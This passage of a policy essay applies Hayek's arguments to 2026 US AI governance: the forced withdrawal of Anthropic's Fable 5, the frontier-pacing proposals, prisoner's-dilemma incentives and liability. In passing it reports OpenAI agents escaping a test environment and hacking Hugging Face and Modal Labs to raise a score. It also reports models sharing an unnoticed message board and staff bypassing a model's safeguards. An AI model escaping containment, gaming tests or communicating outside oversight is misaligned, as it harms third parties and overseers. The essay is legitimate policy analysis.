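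Hayek's essay less clearly supports preempting SB 53. He was worried about states that shelter or steer their own industries, and SB 53 applies to Californian developers as well as to outsiders. He also noted that a single state in a federation finds it hard to restrict working hours or child labour, which is a reason to set such rules federally. If Congress blocks state safety rules and sets none of its own, nobody would require the precautions that Hayek was willing to accept. Unlike the March framework, the FRONTIER Act would avoid that gap.

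### The withdrawal of Fable 5

In late May 2026, Trump called off the signing of an order on AI and cybersecurity about three hours before the ceremony. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks had phoned him that morning, worried that a voluntary review of new models could become licensing. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the draft was about as mild as a federal measure could be. They warned that without it, the government would still get access to models, but through back channels and "on terms set case by case".

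Trump signed a version of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2. It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review. A developer could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model", and the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide using classified tests of the model's ability to attack computers. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days (the draft had allowed 90) before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and could help choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

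Hayek's argument has little force against this kind of review, because developers can decline it and suitably chosen experts can determine whether a model can break into computers. The choice of trusted partners is more troubling, because it lets officials decide which companies get a powerful model first, as Frazier and Rozenshtein concede. Developers will also find it hard to plan around the limit if the tests behind it are secret.

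The agencies had used only ten of their 60 days when the government intervened without them. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. On June 12, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, the government ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't block only foreign nationals, so it shut off both models for every customer, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026).

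The order followed telephone calls from Amazon and at least five other companies. Amazon had shown officials a report on how its staff got past Mythos's safeguards, according to an Axios story that *The Once and Future Fable 2* quotes. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said the government then gave it 90 minutes to comply. Another source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times beforehand and had heard no objection.

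OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had only a limited release that month. Restricting a model is less drastic than withdrawing it, but someone still has to choose who gets access, and access may not help much. The LessWrong post *Fable 6 The Return of the King* complains that even companies in the trusted group couldn't build products on the restricted models, and that security firms and startups would turn to Chinese models.

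### Commands and rules

Hayek would have found the Fable order much easier to attack than SB 1047. In the opening lecture of *Individualism and Economic Order*, he criticizes people who prefer to decide each question "on its merits". He thought this habit leads away from a society based on general principles and towards "a system in which order is created by direct commands".

His argument about knowledge explains why. An official writing a testing rule has to know something about a type of danger, but one who shuts down a single model on a Friday afternoon has to weigh its danger against the losses of everyone using it. Nobody in Washington could have known what those people were doing with Fable 5. Some of them may have been repairing the sort of security flaws that worried the government. Anthropic didn't know most of this either, but its customers could have told it what they needed if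 there had been time.

A general rule also lets people plan. A developer that knows which tests its model must pass can run them before release, and a hospital choosing a model can check that it has passed. Neither can prepare for a decision that depends on a few telephone calls, and if such calls can get a model withdrawn, companies have a reason to make them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic but also develops its own models. Its warning may have been sincere, but a published standard of evidence would have made that easier to judge.

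There is also a case for letting the government act without a general rule. Hayek himself stressed facts of time and place that nobody can write into a rule beforehand, and a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards is such a fact. General rules can also be bad, as SB 1047's computing threshold was. A government that could never act until it had a suitable rule would be helpless in an emergency.

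But a rule can provide for emergencies by specifying who may stop a model, on what evidence, for how long, and how the developer can appeal. Five days after the shutdown, Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) noted that the government had the power to stop a model, but that it was unclear who should decide or what evidence should be enough. Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed mandatory testing and a government power to block or reverse a release when outside assessments showed unacceptable risks. The policy researcher Helen Toner suggested regular assessments of the most capable models inside each company, perhaps every quarter, because a model can be stolen or misused before release.

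The LessWrong post favours leaving such decisions to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, which had thought well of Fable's earlier safeguards. Any of these arrangements would involve more formal regulation than the United States had in June 2026, but would probably leave officials with less arbitrary power. People who oppose every advance rule on Hayekian grounds need to address this, because a government without rules may still intervene.

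### Companies as planners

The economist Daron Acemoglu reads Hayek's argument as a case for decentralization in general. If knowledge is scattered, there is reason to distrust any institution that tries to centralize decisions, including a very large company. An AI company that answers questions for millions of businesses makes some choices for all of them, such as what its model will refuse to do, while knowing little about each one.

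The natural reply is that markets discipline companies, since leaving a company whose model refuses too much is easier than leaving a planned economy. That reply is weaker when customers have few good alternatives, and only a few companies build frontier models. Open models give customers another option, which is one of the better arguments for a16z's defence of them. But nobody can recall published weights, so releasing them, the most decentralized arrangement, also makes a dangerous mistake hardest to correct.

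AI might also weaken Hayek's argument by making central planning possible. In the 1960s the Polish economist Oskar Lange argued that a computer could quickly solve the equations that a market solves by trial and error. Modern AI makes this idea more plausible because it can work with messages, photographs and conversations as well as statistics. It could learn much of what Hayek's shipper knows about half-empty holds, at every port at once.

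Hayekians reply that some of the knowledge a planner needs arises only through exchange. In Vernon Smith's experiments, an AI that could read every trader's card would find the best set of trades immediately, but people outside the laboratory have no cards stating what things are worth to them. A family may not know what a second bedroom is worth to it until it sees the rent and considers what it would have to give up. If a planner asks, the family has reason to exaggerate, since it won't have to pay the amount it names. An AI could predict many such choices from past purchases, but those purchases came from a market, and the predictions would get worse as tastes and products changed.

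The AI could keep its information up to date by offering people real choices at different prices, but then it would be running a market. The reply is therefore strong for new products and changing tastes, and weaker for routine work such as moving known goods between warehouses, which large companies already plan by computer. Better prediction also doesn't settle whose goals the planner should serve.

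## Slowing frontier AI: the 2026 pacing proposals

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to slow their industry. Andreessen wants to leave decisions to "the people with actual information", but many of those people now said that competition kept them from acting on what they knew.

### The statement and the two essays

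The employees warn in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone can understand or control it. They want Washington to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means slowing frontier AI development, by agreement or by law, to gain time for safety work.

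The 1,134 people who signed on the first day included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. As Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, they asked for the option to slow down later, not a pause now. According to Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, one signer, Dean Ball, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". Andreessen's claim that slowing AI leads to deaths still applies to such a plan, but only to the difference between a fast schedule and a faster one.

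A week before the statement, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the episode rattled even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said it had forced the company to pause model training.

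In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because of the incident and because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company with the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian governments.

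At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for legislation. Under these principles, a government agency could block internal training runs as well as releases, and it would hold back models whose safeguards had not kept up with their abilities. This goes well beyond anything in SB 1047, and the investor newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026) calls it close to "a license to train".

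Amodei also wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14 days absurdly short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require a deal with China.

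Hayekians can fairly point to the gap between 14 days and many years, since nobody has a reliable way to work out the right speed. But competition won't lead to the right speed either if much of the harm from going too fast falls on people outside the companies.

### Why a company might not slow down alone

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The signers say that if one company, such as OpenAI, slowed down alone, it would lose business to the others and leave the world little safer. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma.

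Suppose two firms each earn $10 billion if they go at the same speed. If one races while the other slows, the racer takes $8 billion from its rival. Each firm that races also adds $5 billion to the expected losses of both, because a disaster would frighten customers away from the whole industry. These invented amounts give the following results, in billions of dollars:

| | Firm B slows | Firm B races |
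|---|---|---|
| **Firm A slows** | A: 10, B: 10 | A: −3, B: 13 |
| **Firm A races** | A: 13, B: −3 | A: 0, B: 0 |

If B slows, A gets 13 by racing and 10 by slowing. If B races, A gets 0 by racing and loses 3 by slowing. So A races whatever B does, B reasons the same way, and both end up with 0 when they could have had 10 each. The table leaves out everyone else's losses, which may be much larger.

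The firms race because the $8 billion a racer can win is more than the $5 billion it expects to lose. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving denies that the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. Irving thinks the danger is now so great that stopping alone is rational, and that if one lab stopped, others could follow more easily. He would be right if each racing firm added $9 billion to both firms' losses instead of $5 billion. Each firm would then do better by slowing, whatever the other did.

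Companies have slowed down on their own. OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September, according to Parekh, and Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after it announced its delay. So the pressure to race isn't absolute. But a company loses far less from a six-week delay than from one of several years, and investors may have been pleased partly because Amodei's proposed law would slow Anthropic's rivals too.

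The same table can also describe two countries, which have no common government to enforce an agreement. Axios reports that American labs and policymakers fear China would take the lead if the US slowed down alone. This is a serious objection to a purely American pacing law, though it has little to do with Hayek.

### Sacks and Thierer reply

David Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that they are the frontier, so they should go ahead and slow down and stop asking for anything in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he objected to suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and to replacing product liability (a maker's duty to pay for harm from a defective product) with an approval process. He thinks liability and market pressure already discipline AI companies.

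His argument does answer the problem shown in the table. Liability makes racing more expensive for the firm that races, and that firm can win less business if buyers avoid unsafe models. If liability added just $4 billion to a racing firm's own expected losses, both firms would slow down without a cartel or a new agency. Courts would not need to decide how fast the industry should move.

Sacks has reason to worry about a cartel, since rivals who agree to delay their products can keep prices up. Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow. Thompson argues in *Frontier Overhangs* (2026) that pacing would help the leading labs strategically even if they are sincere. Sacks makes the harsher charge of regulatory capture, saying that Anthropic uses fear of AI to get rules that suit it (Fortune, 2026).

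But following his advice that the companies agree among themselves may be illegal. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argued that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter even plainly beneficial cooperation. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond suggests a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing safety practices, paying for outside tests and coordinating delays. The first two carry little danger of price fixing, but coordinated delays carry more. If the companies can't be trusted to set those delays, someone outside the companies has to.

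Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who has long opposed technology regulation, rejects that too. In City Journal's *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety*, he compares the old debate over planned economies with the debate over AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human goals and values. He quotes Hayek's 1974 Nobel lecture on the "pretence of knowledge", the belief that experts understand society well enough to direct it, and asks, "Aligned with whose values?"

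That is a good question to put to a government that wants to dictate what a chatbot says about religion. It is a much weaker objection to testing whether an agent stays inside its testing environment. Hugging Face could object to the break-in without sharing OpenAI's idea of the good life. A company that declares a model safe without understanding it also claims more knowledge than it has.

Thierer's warning does apply to Amodei's proposed power to block training. An agency that used this power would decide in advance which models may exist, much like the permission system in Hayek's 1968 lecture. Amodei wants a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. This would make the agency fairer, but the agency still would not know what a blocked model might have been good for.

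Sacks and Thierer don't speak for Andreessen, whose own comments on related subjects came before the pacing statement. In 2023 he said of AI regulation in general that "Big companies basically want a government-protected cartel" (Fortune, 2023). In June 2026 he blamed regulation, policy choices and limited infrastructure for holding back progress, according to the summary of *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026).

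### When a company owes more than it owns

Suppose releasing a model will earn a company $10 billion and carries a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in harm. The expected harm is 1% of $5 trillion, or $50 billion. But if the company has only $100 billion in assets, it can't pay more than that, so it expects to pay 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion. It releases the model because it expects to come out $9 billion ahead.

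The economist Steven Shavell analyzed this difficulty in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company is "judgment-proof" to the extent that it can't pay what a court orders. Shavell showed that such a company takes too little care and engages too readily in dangerous activities, because it ignores losses it wouldn't have to pay for.

If the company spent $2 billion on tests and safeguards that cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.1%, the public's expected harm would fall by $45 billion, but the company's expected bill would fall by only $0.9 billion. The company would therefore skip these measures, and a manager who thought only of shareholders would be right to do so.

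Andreessen's manifesto contains a possible reply. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of the value it creates, and the rest goes to society. At that rate, a release that earned $10 billion would be worth about $500 billion in all, ten times the expected harm, and forbidding it outright would be a mistake. But Nordhaus's figure is an average for innovation across the American economy over half a century, and it covers only benefits, not the harm a particular product may do to outsiders. Even at $500 billion, the tests would be worthwhile unless the delay destroyed more than about 9% of the model's value.

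Compulsory insurance could make the company pay for the risk. A fair premium for the full $5 trillion would be $50 billion, so the company would have to make the model safer or drop it. Unlike a regulator, insurers would be risking their own money on the estimate, and competition among them might uncover facts about AI risk that no regulator would find. But no insurer could pay $5 trillion, which is several times the capital of the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. An insurer that would go bankrupt in the disaster has the same reason as the company to ignore it.

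Punitive damages, which exceed what the victim lost, are useless once a disaster has bankrupted the company. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil therefore proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts award them after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. In the example, the company escapes liability for $49 billion of expected harm. If half of all such releases caused a small accident first, a penalty of $98 billion for each accident would make up the difference but take nearly everything the company owned. If only one in ten did, the penalty would have to be $490 billion, which is more than the company could pay.

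A government could also require developers to hold assets equal to the harm they might cause. Nobody has $5 trillion to set aside, and a smaller requirement would leave much of the harm uncovered while shutting out the startups that a16z wants to protect. Officials would also have to estimate the harm in advance, which liability was supposed to make unnecessary. Like compulsory insurance, this requirement would be a rule imposed before any harm occurs.

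The same company could pay in full for harm below $100 billion, so Sacks's remedy suits most of the harm that AI is likely to do, provided the victims can prove their case. According to Constantin, European law will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability from December 9, 2026. Victims will then not have to prove carelessness, but the change will not increase what a bankrupt company can pay them.

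Sacks's position also conflicts with that of a16z, Andreessen's own firm. Sacks relies on liability to discipline developers, and the "zero liability at the model layer" that Midha wanted would remove that discipline. Amodei opposes any weakening of existing liability, as quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He also wants regulation in addition to liability. On keeping liability, at least, Amodei is closer to Sacks than a16z is.

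### What buyers can punish

Sacks also counts on the market to discipline AI companies, and Amodei offers some evidence that it can. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few recruits have done this, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers sometimes have a similar effect, and compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

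His account is mostly about workers, not buyers, and he has an interest in believing it. Mowshowitz worries that a candidate may praise a practice to seem a good fit at Anthropic, which would mislead the other company about how much recruits care about it. Customers are most likely to act when they are harmed themselves, for example when an agent cheats on work they paid for.

Buyers have less reason to object when an AI system harms someone else. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face to get a better score on their task, and a customer who cared only about the score might have been pleased.

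OpenAI's training pause in September shows that a leading company can hold back even while competing fiercely, as Sacks said it could. It is much less clear that pressure from customers caused the pause, since a model still in training has no customers to lose. OpenAI may have expected trouble with customers later, but it may equally have feared lawsuits or another federal intervention like the one in June. Or Pachocki and others who thought the race was too fast may have persuaded the company to pause. The pause also did not stop other companies from training their own models.

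### What outsiders can learn from a company

The pacing debate also tests Andreessen's claim that the center "knows nothing". AI companies know more about their models than officials do, which could be a reason to leave them alone or to make them share what they know.

The people closest to a model can also miss things. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and discovered this only after the Hugging Face break-in.

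Outside inspectors might have noticed the board sooner, which is a reason to let them in. But Hammond points out that METR, one of the evaluators Amodei has in mind, could not assess how well models work on their own beyond 13 hours. Full publication would also be risky, because a published recipe for faster research would make the race worse.

Bank supervisors face a similar difficulty and handle it by examining confidential records without publishing them. Amodei's embedded evaluators would work similarly. According to Constantin, Sacks has questioned METR's independence, and his concern is reasonable as long as a company can choose who inspects it and what they may publish. A legal right of inspection would help, but officials applying a pacing law would still need another way to decide how fast AI should improve.

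### Markets that need fewer people

Sacks and Amodei both focus on what AI companies and their models might do wrong. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for people to lose out even if no model ever escapes or attacks anyone. Companies serve human wants partly because they need people as workers and customers. People spend their wages on what they want, and producers learn about that demand from prices.

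If AI does most work more cheaply, wages will make up a smaller share of income, and what workers want will have less effect on prices. Production would increasingly serve the machines' owners, or AI systems that trade with one another. This could happen without any company acting recklessly, since each one that replaces its staff is responding sensibly to its costs. Hayek's tin market would still work in that the price would rise when a mine closed, but the tin might go to data centres because the people who wanted it could no longer afford it.

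People could instead own shares in AI companies, or receive part of the profits through taxes, and keep spending much as they do now. Kulveit and colleagues reply that governments also heed citizens partly because they need citizens' taxes and labour, a reason that would weaken at the same time. This is a forecast with little direct evidence so far. Oil states are a rough comparison, since their governments can also live on income that few workers produce, and their record is mixed. Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, shares the revenue widely, while the rulers of Equatorial Guinea have kept much of their country's oil revenue for themselves.
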